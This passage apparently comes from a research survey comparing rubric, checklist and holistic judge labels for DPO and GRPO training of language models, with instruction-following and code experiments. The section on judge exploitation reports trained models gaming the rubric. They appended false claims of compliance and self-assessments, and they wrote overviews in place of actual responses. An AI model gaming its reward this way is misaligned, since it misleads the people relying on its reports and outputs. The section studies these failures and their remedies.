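With DPO, the basic version of ReVeR raised the average by 4.0 points, compared with 1.6 for Rubric-ARM and 1.2 for Rubric-RM. Its lead was widest on MulDimIF and under IFEval's strict scoring, where small mistakes in counting or format matter. On Arena-Hard it was only 1 to 2 points ahead of the pairwise judges.

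All the judges in this experiment use rubrics, so it doesn't directly compare rubrics with holistic verdicts. ReVeR scores responses separately, but it also has a code interpreter, a newer base model, different rubrics and a minimum score gap for its pairs. The results are therefore not clear evidence that separate scores are better than comparisons, which would contradict the CriterAlign results on code. Liu and Wang did not isolate the interpreter's effect by training a model on labels from ReVeR without it.

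Tests of judge accuracy suggest that running code matters a great deal. TIR-Judge, an earlier system, runs code but doesn't give a verdict on each criterion. Its larger version chose correctly on 83.0% of response pairs based on IFEval, about the same as ReVeR's 81.4% and well above Rubric-ARM's 70.8%. On pairs based on IFBench, ReVeR scored 73.8% and TIR-Judge 68.4%, so judging each criterion may help there.

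ReVeR and RLCF also seem to disagree about where criteria should come from. Viswanathan and colleagues got better results when they showed the checklist writer some failed responses. Liu and Wang argue that this ties a rubric too closely to those responses, so it misses requirements that all of them meet or all of them break. Yet in ReVeR they prompt the rubric writer to consider how a superficially relevant response could fail. The benefit may come from considering how responses fail, whether the writer sees the failures or works them out.

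### Why a less accurate judge can train a better model

RLCF's checklist labels produced the best model for following instructions, even though its checklist judge did worse than the specialised reward models on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the better of two responses. The checklist judge was right on 88.5% of the reasoning pairs and 71.4% of the safety pairs, compared with 97.3% and 90.5% for ArmoRM. Skywork did better still.

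The two tests used different checklists, which partly explains the results. For RewardBench, Viswanathan and colleagues wrote the checklists without responses from other models, so the judge lacked the lists of failures that had helped in training. RewardBench also covers different material, including safety. RLCF is not meant to replace safety training, and a poor safety score is weak evidence about whether a judge can spot a missing paragraph.

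A hypothetical example shows how much the mix of pairs can matter. Suppose judge A is right on 95% of ordinary pairs and 60% of pairs that depend on an explicit constraint, while judge B is right on 80% and 75%, respectively. On a benchmark with 10% constraint pairs, A scores 91.5% and B scores 79.5%. On training data with 70% constraint pairs, A labels 70.5% correctly and B labels 76.5%.

The responses differ as well as the prompts. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmarks use responses from other models, whereas reinforcement learning applies the reward model to on-policy responses, which come from the model being trained. Both responses in an RLCF pair also come from the model being trained, so they are likely to share a style and a level of knowledge. A judge that can tell a strong model's responses from a weak model's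 may be much worse at telling these apart.

A reward model's accuracy may also stop making much difference above a certain level. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used a range of reward models for reinforcement learning on one policy. Those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good results. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or had been trained on different kinds of prompt. A mismatch in base model may have held back Skywork and ArmoRM, which derive from Gemma and Llama, while the trained model is a Qwen. But it can't be the only cause of weaker results, because the holistic judge was also a Qwen and did worse than either on InFoBench.

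Even a judge that is excellent at finding the best of several responses can pair it with an uninformative alternative for DPO. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) compared two sets of 4,000 pairs that differed only in the ranking rule, using the same base model, scoring model, pool of responses and training recipe. One set ranked responses with a hard gate, under which strong scores elsewhere can't make up for a failed component, and the other added the component scores with equal weights. After DPO, sampled responses hit the target 31.1% of the time with the gate and 13.4% with the sum.

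Liu and Wang's tuned rubrics suggest another reason for the gap between accuracy and usefulness. The reinforcement learning rewards a rubric only if it gives the preferred response a strictly higher score. If both responses are in Spanish, a rule that requires Spanish can't separate them, so it gets no reward. After tuning, the rubric writer used more graded principles, and hard rules fell from 66% to 53% of its criteria on instruction-following prompts. One requirement it dropped was that the whole response be in Spanish.

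That rule would still be essential for judging a new response in English. The tuning raised average accuracy on preference benchmarks from 68.1% to 69.1%, but on instruction-following prompts, a score combining coverage and precision showed agreement with experts' rubrics falling from 46.3 to 38.1. The model trained with these rubrics scored 0.5 points lower on average with DPO but 0.8 points higher with GRPO. Each result comes from a single training run, so the effect on trained models is uncertain.

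The more accurate judge is sometimes also the more useful one for training. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Rubric-ARM was more accurate than Rubric-RM, averaging 74.8% against 70.1%, and its labels also gave better DPO results. Benchmark accuracy is a reasonable way to rule out poor judges, but a small DPO run on the intended prompts is more informative for choosing between two good ones.

### When training exploits the judge

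A model can also raise its rubric scores without getting better, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score $J$ as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise:

$$J=r_{\text{true}}+B+\epsilon$$

The biases include a preference for long responses and for responses that contain self-praise. Reward hacking happens when training increases $B$ instead of $r_{\text{true}}$.

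The formula helps explain why the danger grows during training. If the three parts vary independently and follow normal distributions, each part's expected share of a score gap equals its share of the total variance. With standard deviations of 2 for quality, 1 for bias and 1 for noise, the variances are 4, 1 and 1, so a gap of 6 points reflects on average 4 points of quality and 1 of bias. Once training has made most responses good, the standard deviation of quality might fall to 0.5. Bias would then account on average for 44% of a gap and quality for only 11%. These figures are only a rough guide, because bias and quality aren't independent in practice.

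In the GRPO run with Rubric-ARM, the model's uncorrected Arena-Hard score rose by 9.1 points to 62.0, but most of the gain disappeared after the correction for style. Its IFEval average fell below the starting model's, and its MulDimIF score dropped from 51.7 to 39.3. Liu and Wang found that the model had learned to add claims of compliance to its responses. Of its 541 IFEval responses, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of those included an explicit claim to have followed the instructions. The starting model had 10 such endings and one such claim.

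These additions broke some of the instructions they claimed to follow. The model's accuracy rose by 12 points under IFEval's loose scoring, which ignores opening and closing lines. The model also failed 63% of MulDimIF's capitalisation constraints, up from 4%. No model trained with ReVeR made more than two explicit claims of compliance on IFEval. A response's claims about itself can't change a program's word count, but this protects only requirements that code can check.

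Using the same judge and starting model, Xu and colleagues had found that GRPO raised strict IFEval accuracy by prompt from 72.5% to 76.2%. In Liu and Wang's run, it fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. The training settings may explain part of the difference. Liu and Wang used twice the learning rate and a tenth of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so their model could move further towards whatever the judge rewarded.

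DPO with Rubric-ARM's labels caused no such collapse. A DPO dataset is fixed before training, so the model can't try new phrases and learn which ones the judge scores highly, but it can still learn any bias in the labels. In early RLCF experiments, models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, which satisfied the checklist without doing the task. Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding the same maximum-weight item to every checklist. It requires a response to address the request directly, leave out irrelevant material and suit the context. Iterative DPO gives a model more chances to exploit the judge, because the judge labels new responses in each round, but the average score of Xu and colleagues' model rose throughout three rounds.

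Other researchers have found the same behaviour and tried different remedies. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier report in which models wrote long self-evaluations to fool a rubric judge, and the developers added criteria against this. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria from the reward at each training step, so the model has no fixed target to exploit.

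*Rubric Dropout* tested this with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using a stronger judge to check whether the responses had really improved. Removing 30–50% of the criteria worked best, and the stronger judge's scores rose by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on the other. The criteria can't change at every step in a DPO dataset, but a builder could relabel each pair several times, leaving out different criteria each time. If the winner keeps changing, the label depends heavily on a few criteria, which are worth checking before training.

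## Instruction tasks: experiments where simpler labels did as well or better

In the RLCF experiments, checklist labels gave a better model than an overall score from the same judge. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *AIR*. Their best model was trained on labels from a judge that gave each response one overall score, and their worst on labels from a judge that first answered a list of questions about the task.

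### Six ways to prompt one judge

He et al. trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an eight-billion-parameter model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They took prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and responses from a pool of 17 open models that included the one being trained. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored four responses to each prompt from 0 to 9, and these scores determined the pairs for plain DPO.

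The six arms of the experiment used the same instructions and the same number of pairs, and differed only in the judge's prompt. In the simplest arm, the judge scored one response at a time. In the other five, it scored two responses together, once in each order to cancel out any preference for the first. Some of these prompts included general guidelines (8–9 for an exceptional response, 2–3 for a poor one with significant problems), and some required the pros and cons of each response before the scores. The most detailed prompt added questions written for the task.

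He and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, and again with prompts from UltraFeedback. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, with MT-Bench rescaled to a 100-point scale. Three of the published averages for the repeats don't match the scores they summarise, so the table uses recalculated figures.

| What the judge saw and did | Main run | Qwen judge | UltraFeedback prompts |
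|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 34.03 | 34.03 | 34.03 |
| One response, one score | 43.45 | 43.42 | 42.66 |
| Two responses, a score for each | 41.47 | 41.27 | 41.34 |
| Two responses, guidelines | 41.30 | 41.79 | 41.35 |
| Two responses, explanations | 41.75 | 41.90 | 40.74 |
| Two responses, guidelines and explanations | 41.23 | 41.04 | 41.93 |
| Two responses, task-specific questions and explanations | 40.33 | 40.81 | 40.51 |

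The simplest prompt came first and the most detailed came last in all three runs. If the six prompts were equally good and the runs were independent, the chance of both repeats having the same first and last prompts as the main run would be 1 in 900. The runs share a starting model and benchmarks, so they aren't fully independent, but luck is still an unlikely explanation for the order.

The size of the differences is less certain. Nearly half of the simplest prompt's two-point lead over the plain two-response prompt in the main run comes from MT-Bench, which has only 80 conversations. All six arms improved the model by at least 6.3 points, about two thirds of the largest gain, so this starting model seems to benefit from almost any sensible preference data. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that DPO on pairs of responses from weak models, with the chosen ones from a three-billion-parameter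 model, raised the same starting model's score 0.4 points more than the official Tülu 3 preference data did.

### What the most detailed prompt asked for

The appendix to AIR shows that the most detailed arm differed from RLCF in several ways. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model than the judge, wrote four to seven yes/no questions from the conversation alone. In a single pass, the judge answered every question for both responses, with a short explanation for each answer. It then compared the responses and gave each an overall score from 0 to 9.

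So this arm tests an overall score given with a checklist in view. Unlike RLCF's judge, the judge here didn't score the items separately, and no formula combined its answers. It was instructed to base the score on the number of yes answers and on how well the response met each criterion, but it decided how to do that. In the printed prompt, the questions also replace the general guidelines.

Some of the questions probably did little to separate good responses from very good ones. For a request to summarise a marketing book as bullet points, one question was whether the points were concise and easy to understand, and another was whether the summary was clear. Most competent responses would pass both.

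In the main run, the most detailed arm scored 3.12 points below the simplest. Most of this gap appeared before any checklist was used. Showing the judge two responses together accounts for 1.98 points, adding guidelines and explanations for 0.24, and replacing the guidelines with checklist questions for 0.90. With the Qwen judge, this last step lowered the score by only 0.23 points.

He and colleagues found evidence against only one way of using a checklist, in which the judge handles two responses and all the questions at once. They never had the judge use the checklist on a single response, either to score it item by item or to give it an overall score after answering the questions. They also had no arm in which the judge simply picked the better response; even the plain two-response prompt asked for a number for each.

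That may help explain the conflict with CriterAlign, where Li and colleagues got better results from comparisons than from separate scores. CriterAlign used judgements of which program was better and measured agreement with people, while AIR used two scores and measured the trained model's performance.

He and colleagues suggest that two responses overload the judge's context and that a checklist narrows its judgement too much, but they tested neither idea. Weak questions from the smaller model could have had the same effect. He and colleagues also report that the six prompts produced highly consistent preferences. The differences between the models therefore probably come from a minority of the labels or from which pairs ended up in each dataset.

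Results on the individual benchmarks were more mixed than the average. The task-specific questions gave a higher score on LiveBench than guidelines and explanations in all three runs, by 0.9, 2.6 and 1.1 points. LiveBench has 1,136 questions with objectively correct answers, so a couple of points could be chance, although the difference was in the same direction each time. On Arena-Hard and WildBench, the task-specific questions gave the lowest scores of any arm in every run. WildBench's GPT-4o judge also uses task-specific checklists, which it applies to responses to real users' requests, but this similarity to the labels didn't help here.

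### Score gaps and repeated scores

He and colleagues also compared pairs with different score gaps, using the simplest prompt and datasets of similar size. Training on pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave an average score 1.29 points higher than training on pairs with a gap of 1, and 5.42 points higher than training on pairs with a gap of 4 or more. On Arena-Hard, these differences were 0.2 and 11.8 points. He and colleagues think that pairs with narrow gaps are noisy and that pairs with wide gaps lead to overfitting.

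The poor result for wide gaps seems to contradict Melikidze and colleagues, who got large gains by pairing the best response with the worst, but it may be partly due to the choice of prompts. Melikidze and colleagues varied the pairs and kept the prompts the same, while a rule that accepts only gaps of 4 or more also changes which prompts are used. In a separate test, He and colleagues had five responses scored per prompt and found that prompts with a score variance of at most 1.5 gave the best results. None of those prompts could supply a gap of 4 or more, because if two of five scores are 4 apart, the variance is at least 1.6.

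The pool of models may matter too. Fifteen of the 17 averaged between 6.1 and 7.1, while Phi-3-mini averaged 3.6. Many of the pairs with the widest gaps probably had a Phi-3-mini response as the rejected one. A model trained on those pairs can learn to avoid Phi-3-mini's habits without learning much about quality.

The absolute level of the scores made a larger difference. With the same distribution of score gaps, training on pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 gave results 9.35 points higher on average than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. A pair scored 9 and 7 is therefore much better training material than a pair scored 5 and 3.

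He and colleagues combined their findings in a series of runs with 14,000 pairs. Replacing two-response scores with single-response scores raised the average by 1.78 points, from 40.37 to 42.15. Better selection of pairs and prompts then added 3.53 points, of which only 0.45 came from preferring moderate gaps and 1.36 from preferring high absolute scores.

Using one score from the judge's most likely output gave a model 1.9 points better than using the mean of five sampled scores. It also beat weighting each possible score by its probability, by 1.4 points. He and colleagues attribute this to the noise that sampling adds, but averaging also turns ties into tiny gaps. Two responses that both get a 7 might average 7.2 and 7.0, and they could then enter the dataset as a pair with an almost meaningless label. Ties and one-point gaps were the most common outcomes in AIR, so this could affect many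 pairs. Requiring a minimum gap would remove these near-ties, and averaging might then perform better.

### Why AIR and RLCF disagree

Both experiments used ordinary DPO and a judge with about 70 billion parameters. Almost everything else differed.

| | AIR, task-specific questions | RLCF |
|---|---|---|
| Model before DPO | Supervised fine-tuning only | Full instruction model |
| Source of the responses | A pool of models | The model being trained |
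| Responses judged together | Two | One |
| Author of the criteria | 8B model that saw only the conversation | 72B model that also saw responses of varying quality |
| Answer to each item | Yes or no | 0 to 100, sometimes with a program |
| Final score | Judge's overall score | Weighted mean of the items |
| Repeated scoring | Once in each order | 25 samples per item |
| Pair selection | Same number of pairs as other arms | The 40% with the widest gap on one item |
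| Benchmarks | Chat, reasoning, mathematics and code | Explicit constraints and chat |

The choice of benchmarks can't fully explain the reversal. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, checklist labels also beat the same judge's overall scores on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, where AIR's results would suggest the opposite. The benchmarks may explain part of the reversal, because AIR could easily have missed the kind of improvement for which checklists are most useful. It has no separate result for a test of explicit constraints. IFEval is one of ten tests in its Eurus suite, so if the ten count equally, a 5-point gain on IFEval would raise the overall average by only 0.1.

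The number of responses judged together is a more likely explanation, since it accounts for most of the deficit within AIR. The ReVeR results also suggest this. Liu and Wang got better DPO models from separate scores than from pairwise rubric judges, though ReVeR's ability to run code may explain part of the difference.

How the criteria were written probably matters too. RLCF lost much of its benefit when the checklists were written from the request alone, even with a 72-billion-parameter model writing them. AIR used a similar procedure with a model about a ninth of that size. The C2 experiments found that rubrics written by small models can mislead a judge.

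Pair selection and repeated scoring look less important, since RLCF kept most of its benefit with a different selection rule or fewer samples. AIR's result on averaging is about overall scores, where many ties may be the problem. It doesn't imply that averaging harms scores for separate items.

The source of the responses may explain more of the difference between AIR and RLCF than any detail of the checklist, because the overall score also performed differently in the two experiments. In AIR, the overall score raised Arena-Hard from 13.8 to 33.8 and beat labels from the Skywork reward model on every benchmark. In RLCF, it left Arena-Hard almost unchanged, and Skywork's labels did better than it on both chat tests.

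Responses from a varied pool often differ in obvious ways, so an overall score can identify the better one, and a model without preference training can learn a lot from the resulting labels. RLCF's two responses came from one model that already followed instructions well. They would often deserve nearly the same overall score, and a missed requirement might be the only useful difference between them. If this is right, checklists help most late in training, when a model is learning from its own responses, and add little when the responses vary widely in quality. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither experiment tested it.

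### An experiment that would decide

The cheapest useful experiment to add would be one that AIR did not run, in which the same judge scores each response alone on every checklist item and a formula averages the scores. If this beat the single overall score, AIR's poor result for checklists would be mostly due to how the judge used them.

A fuller experiment would label one fixed set of response pairs in four ways, scoring the responses one or two at a time, and either overall or item by item. Using the same pairs would prevent ties and selection rules from changing the data. Researchers could then repeat the comparison with two sources of responses (a varied pool and the model in training) and two checklist writers (one that sees only the request and one that has also seen failures). The benchmarks would need to cover both explicit constraints and general chat, and score them separately.

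If checklists did better only on responses from the model in training, the source of the responses would explain the conflict. If they did better on responses from both sources when the judge scored each response separately, the judging format would be the better explanation. If only checklists based on failures did better, the quality of the criteria would be the likely explanation.

Each arm would need several training runs. If the average score has a standard deviation of 0.7 points across repeated runs, the difference between two arms has a standard error of 0.57 with three runs per arm. That is small enough to confirm a gap of 2 points but not one of 0.9. Ten runs per arm would reduce the standard error to 0.31.

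It is also unclear which kind of label would work better for training models in expert fields. Yang and colleagues compared lawyers' rubric scores with the lawyers' pairwise judgements but didn't train models on them, and they say that nobody yet knows the answer. They also suggest that a rubric could guide a comparison without producing the score. AIR's most detailed arm did roughly that and got poor results, but its questions came from a small model, and a rubric written by an expert might do better.

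### A simple label that failed

Not every simple label works well. In *BridgeAlign*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a rubric with the rule of always preferring human writing. They collected web documents on the humanities and social sciences and had a model clean them up. For each document, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote an instruction that could have produced it, then its own response to that instruction. The document and the response formed a pair.

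One set of labels always marked the web document as chosen. The other marked whichever text scored higher on a rubric of 12 criteria, including accuracy, depth of knowledge and emotional force. Both sets covered the same documents and were used to train Qwen3-8B with ordinary DPO. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates against the starting model.

| Training labels | Average of 17 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
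|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 60.70 | 50.00% |
| Web document always chosen | 60.40 | 50.18% |
| Higher rubric score chosen | 61.93 | 51.80% |

The rubric did 1.53 points better, but against a weak baseline. It scored the model's text higher in 77.6% of pairs and lower in 15.7%, so it reversed most of the labels. A rule that always chose the model's text would have agreed with the rubric on 83% of the pairs that weren't tied. Peng and colleagues didn't test this rule or a holistic judge, so the gain may have little to do with the 12 criteria. The model that wrote the responses also applied the rubric, and they acknowledge that it may overrate its own writing.

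Their tables contain no cleaner comparison between a rubric and a simpler judgement of quality. Training on other datasets gave averages of up to 62.39, above the rubric's 61.93, but those datasets have different prompts and responses. A version with a general-purpose rubric scored 61.35, but it also used different documents.

The rule about human writing probably failed because it taught the model to recognise the source of a text. The training loss fell faster under this rule than with rubric labels, as one would expect if the two sources were easy to tell apart. In a more extreme case in AIR, every chosen response came from another model and every rejected one from the model in training, and the average on three benchmarks was 15.88, slightly below the starting model's 16.87. Reversing the sources gave 23.37, and mixing both sources among the chosen and rejected responses gave 29.39.

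Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, saw a similar problem when they trained Index-1.9B, a small chat model, at the video platform Bilibili. They first considered pairing human-written refusals with the model's own responses to teach it to refuse unsafe requests. The model assigned very low probability to the human refusals, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. Training on refusals that the model generated itself, with a suitable system prompt, avoided these side effects.

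Peng and colleagues got their best result by changing how they built the pairs. They took the document with the higher rubric score and had a model make it worse on four criteria, such as thematic depth, while keeping its readability and practical usefulness. They used the original as the chosen response and the degraded version as the rejected one. This raised the average to 63.05. When they always degraded the model's document, the average was 61.67, although the two methods start from the same text for more than three quarters of the prompts. The rubric may therefore have been more useful for constructing close comparisons than for labelling existing ones, though each figure comes from one training run.

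### Tasks without a list of requirements

A checklist is less useful when nobody can say in advance what a good response must contain. From their work on Index-1.9B, Li and colleagues conclude that preference learning helps most on tasks whose criteria are "discriminative rather than enumerable", meaning that people can tell which of two answers is better but can't list everything that makes it better.

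They scored the model before and after DPO on more than 300 prompts, using a three-point scale.

| Task | Before DPO | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2.469 | 2.593 | +0.124 |
| Open-ended questions | 2.695 | 2.735 | +0.040 |
| Instruction following | 2.143 | 2.178 | +0.035 |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 1.951 | 1.963 | +0.012 |
| Knowledge | 2.218 | 2.123 | −0.095 |

Writing improved most, which supports the claim, but open-ended questions improved only slightly more than instruction following. The knowledge score fell by more than twice as much as the open-ended score rose. With about 60 prompts per task, changes of a few hundredths are weak evidence.

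The labels also differed between tasks, because a reward model scored the writing responses while people built and labelled the instruction-following pairs. The experiment compares a model before and after DPO, so it can't show that a rubric would have done worse on writing. Its findings are consistent with the difference between general chat and explicit constraints in the RLCF results.

Developers still use overall scores for new models. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two open Japanese models, the larger with 32 billion parameters. For most prompts, the model being trained wrote four responses, and gpt-oss-120b gave each a single helpfulness score from 1 to 10. The judge's instructions named six qualities, including correctness, depth and creativity, but didn't ask for a separate score for each. The highest-scoring response became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring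 became the rejected one.

The developers kept a pair only if the best score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, which limits how much the model can learn about length. Safety prompts had their own judge instructions and a scale from 1 to 5. The developers ended up with 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. Liu and colleagues didn't compare these labels with rubric scores, so their choice is evidence of what developers find practical, but provides little evidence about which labels train better models. Scoring four responses one at a time takes four calls to the judge, comparing every pair in both orders takes twelve, and scoring each response separately on six checklist items takes 24.

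## Code tasks: quality criteria, unit tests and localised errors

Unlike most chat responses, programs can be checked by a computer. If a program has to find the shortest schedule for a list of tasks, a developer can run it on ten lists with known answers, and nobody has to judge whether it works.

Suppose such a program has four functions, and an error in the last one makes it fail two of the ten tests. Feedback on it could take any of these forms:

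| Feedback | What it records |
|---|---|
| Quality scores | Readability 4 out of 5, efficiency 3 out of 5 |
| Test result | Fail |
| Pass rate | 8 of 10 tests |
| Location | The error is in the fourth function |

The quality scores are ordinary rubric scores, and the unit-test pass rate is like a checklist score computed automatically. The error location identifies the faulty part of the response, but the plain DPO loss cannot use this information. The simplest label is the overall test result, which is accurate and easy to obtain once good tests exist. Richer feedback on code therefore has to improve on that result, which is a better label than a holistic judge's verdict.

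### Criteria that leave out correctness

*CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024) applies the UltraFeedback procedure to 10,000 programming instructions, with responses from a pool of 14 models and GPT-3.5 as the judge. The dataset covers five criteria: instruction-following, explanation, complexity and efficiency, readability, and coding style. But the judge scores the responses to each instruction on only one criterion, so there is no aggregate score, and a response preferred for its readability may be slow.

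For DPO, Weyssow and colleagues paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. They trained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct with DPO on these pairs, with ordinary fine-tuning on a separate set of GPT-4's responses, or with both in turn. Two judges then rated the models' responses to 500 held-out instructions on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Training | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
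| None | 6.00 | 4.72 |
| Fine-tuning | 6.51 | 5.84 |
| DPO | 7.15 | 5.08 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 7.36 | 5.85 |

DPO raised the score by 1.15 points when GPT-3.5 was the judge, but GPT-3.5 had also labelled the training pairs. With GPT-4 as judge, the gain was 0.36, and DPO added only 0.01 to a model that had already been fine-tuned. Much of the improvement may come from traits that GPT-3.5 in particular scores highly.

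The effect on correctness was worse. Fine-tuning alone raised pass@1 on HumanEval from 37.9% to 51.2%, but DPO then lowered it to 43.1%. That drop is equivalent to 13 of the 164 problems, or about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning.

None of the five criteria requires a program to pass tests. A well-commented program with a bug can therefore be chosen over a terse one that works, and DPO then makes the buggy code more likely. A good judge might have considered correctness anyway, but GPT-3.5 gave programs similar scores whether they passed or failed their tests. GPT-4's scores followed the test results more closely. Overfitting may also have contributed, because the model trained for five passes through the data, until it ranked all its training pairs correctly.

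A later version of the paper compares the judges' ratings with those of two of its authors, who rated 20 responses per criterion. On readability, GPT-3.5's agreement with them was 0.83 and 0.91 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while GPT-4's was only 0.48 and 0.43. On instruction-following, GPT-3.5's agreement with them was only 0.29 and 0.32, well below the 0.57 between the two authors. Ratings up to two points apart counted as agreement, which is generous on a ten-point scale. Even so, the results suggest that a judge that rates readability reliably can still be unreliable about whether a response does what the user asked.

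No model in the experiment learned from plain pairwise verdicts or from test results, so the experiment provides no evidence that the five criteria are better or worse than a simpler label. It shows the risk of leaving the most important criterion out of a rubric, even if the other criteria are sensible. The models and judges are old, and a current judge would probably notice more bugs.

### A rubric with tests as a gate

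In *Beyond Correct Patches*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used both test results and quality scores to label responses to a code repair task. The model had to explain what was wrong with a program and supply a corrected version. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including conciseness, completeness and how easily a developer could act on the advice. A response was accepted if its code passed every test and its mean score was at least 4. Each training pair contained an accepted response and a rejected one.

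Under this rule, code that fails its tests can never be the chosen response. But the rule doesn't distinguish a response rejected for a broken program from one rejected because its explanation averaged 3.9, even though its program works.

Fang and colleagues compared plain DPO with their own method, DPO-f+, apparently on the same pairs. DPO-f+ first trains a reward model $r$ on the pairs and then adds its scores to the loss. With $m$ for the implicit reward margin, and leaving out a penalty for drifting from the reference model, the printed formula is

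$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(m+\lambda\,[\,r(y_w)-r(y_l)\,]\big)$$

They say that clear wins produce larger updates and near-ties smaller ones, but this formula does the reverse. A reward term of 2 lowers a pair's initial weight from 0.5 to 0.12, while a near-tie with a term of 0.1 lowers it only to 0.48. The offset losses described earlier subtract the gap, which would raise the first weight to 0.88. Either the formula contains a sign error, or the method works for a reason other than the one given.

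The reward model also learned only which response in each pair was accepted. The seven scores influenced training only through these labels, so the experiment doesn't test whether using separate criterion scores in the loss would help.

The next table gives results for CodeLlama-7B. The last row comes from a second run with professional tasks. SWE-bench Lite contains 300 real bug reports from software projects, and a model resolves one if its patch passes the project's tests.

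| Measure | Before training | DPO | DPO-f+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, beginners' programs | 8.44% | 10.85% | 14.15% |
| Pass@5, beginners' programs | 23.23% | 26.69% | 41.51% |
| Mean of the seven criteria, GPT-4 | 3.09 | 3.18 | 3.79 |
| Share of developers' choices | 22.6% | 23.1% | 54.3% |
| SWE-bench Lite issues resolved | 6 | 15 | 20 |

The developers' choices are the best evidence for DPO-f+, since GPT-4 had also scored the training data. The 200 developers made 4,000 choices between the three models' responses and picked DPO-f+ more than twice as often as either alternative. The lead of five issues on SWE-bench Lite is about the size of its standard error and could be due to chance. The published pass@3 for the untrained model, 10.91%, can't be right, because with five samples per program it must be at least 60% of pass@5.

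Plain DPO seems to have learned very little in this experiment. Developers chose its feedback hardly more often than the untrained model's. On held-out pairs, it gave the accepted response the higher likelihood 62.1% of the time, up from 58.9% before training, while DPO-f+ reached 88.3%. A better-tuned DPO run might have closed much of the gap with DPO-f+. The data were also narrow, with 6,284 pairs built from variations on beginners' solutions to three C++ exercises, and the test programs came from the same exercises.

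In about 19% of the cases where DPO-f+ did worse than another model, its feedback was much longer but no more useful, perhaps because higher completeness offset lower conciseness in the mean score.

### When imitating good code is enough

In the CodeUltraFeedback experiment, fine-tuning improved correctness more than DPO did. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) investigated when this happens in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*. They expected fine-tuning to be enough when the chosen response is already as good as possible, such as a program that passes every test, and DPO to improve the results further when a better response might exist, such as a faster program that nobody has found yet.

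Their argument uses a model that can give three responses: the chosen one in a pair (probability 0.3), the rejected one (0.2) and a third (0.5). Fine-tuning on the chosen response moves its probability towards 1. DPO can reduce its loss to zero by only eliminating the rejected response, for example with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8. The chosen response is then less likely than before, and the third, which does not appear in the data, is more likely. This does harm if the third response is wrong and helps if it is faster than the chosen one. Nothing in the loss makes the helpful case more likely, so the outcome depends on what the model already tends to write.

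Yin and colleagues trained six models with one to seven billion parameters. The labels came from software tools rather than a judge or rubric. Tests measured correctness, the program Pylint flagged untidy code, and a counter recorded how many processor instructions each solution used. In the pairs that compared efficiency, both programs had passed all their tests.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The last column gives the number of models that improved when DPO followed fine-tuning. Except for security, which has its own benchmark, each result is the share of 500 problems for which at least one of five programs passed every test and met the stated goal.

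| Goal | Start | DPO | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then DPO | Models helped by adding DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.8% | 25.4% | 27.0% | 25.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Secure | 70.2% | 71.9% | 86.8% | 86.4% | 3 of 6 |
| Tidy | 18.0% | 23.0% | 23.6% | 22.6% | 0 of 6 |
| Efficient | 18.4% | 17.8% | 18.4% | 18.8% | 4 of 6 |
| Simple in structure | 6.6% | 18.6% | 22.8% | 20.4% | 1 of 6 |

The results support the expectation about fine-tuning, since adding DPO never improved correctness or tidiness and had mixed effects on security. They give much weaker support for using DPO on open-ended goals. DPO improved efficiency in four models, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points, or one or two problems out of 500, and it lowered efficiency by 2.6 points in another model.

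The efficiency results look better among programs that passed their tests, where the share that were efficient rose in five of six models. DPO may therefore make working programs faster but slightly less common, which is a reasonable trade only for someone who can test the output and discard failures.

Fine-tuning probably had an advantage because people and much larger models had written the programs, so it gave the small models direct access to better solutions, whereas DPO tends to work better on responses close to the model's own. Yin and colleagues also tried mixing the two losses in a single run. Fine-tuning dominates while the model still assigns the good programs a low probability, and DPO takes over as that probability rises. They report that the mixture matched or beat both other strategies.

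### Judging several qualities of code

Tools can count instructions, but labelling pairs for readability requires a judge. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) report that most reward models are poor at this. They built a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages, with each pair testing one of five criteria. They then trained their own reward models on more than 350,000 pairs.

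Many of the training pairs came from GitHub, where developers record each change to a program. If a change has a single clear purpose, such as fixing a security flaw, the old and new versions form a pair that differs mainly on one known criterion. These pairs resemble the edited responses described earlier, except that programmers had already made the edits for purposes other than training.

The table compares a Themis model with a general-purpose reward model from Skywork. Both have eight billion parameters and derive from Qwen3.

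| Criterion | Skywork | Themis |
|---|---|---|
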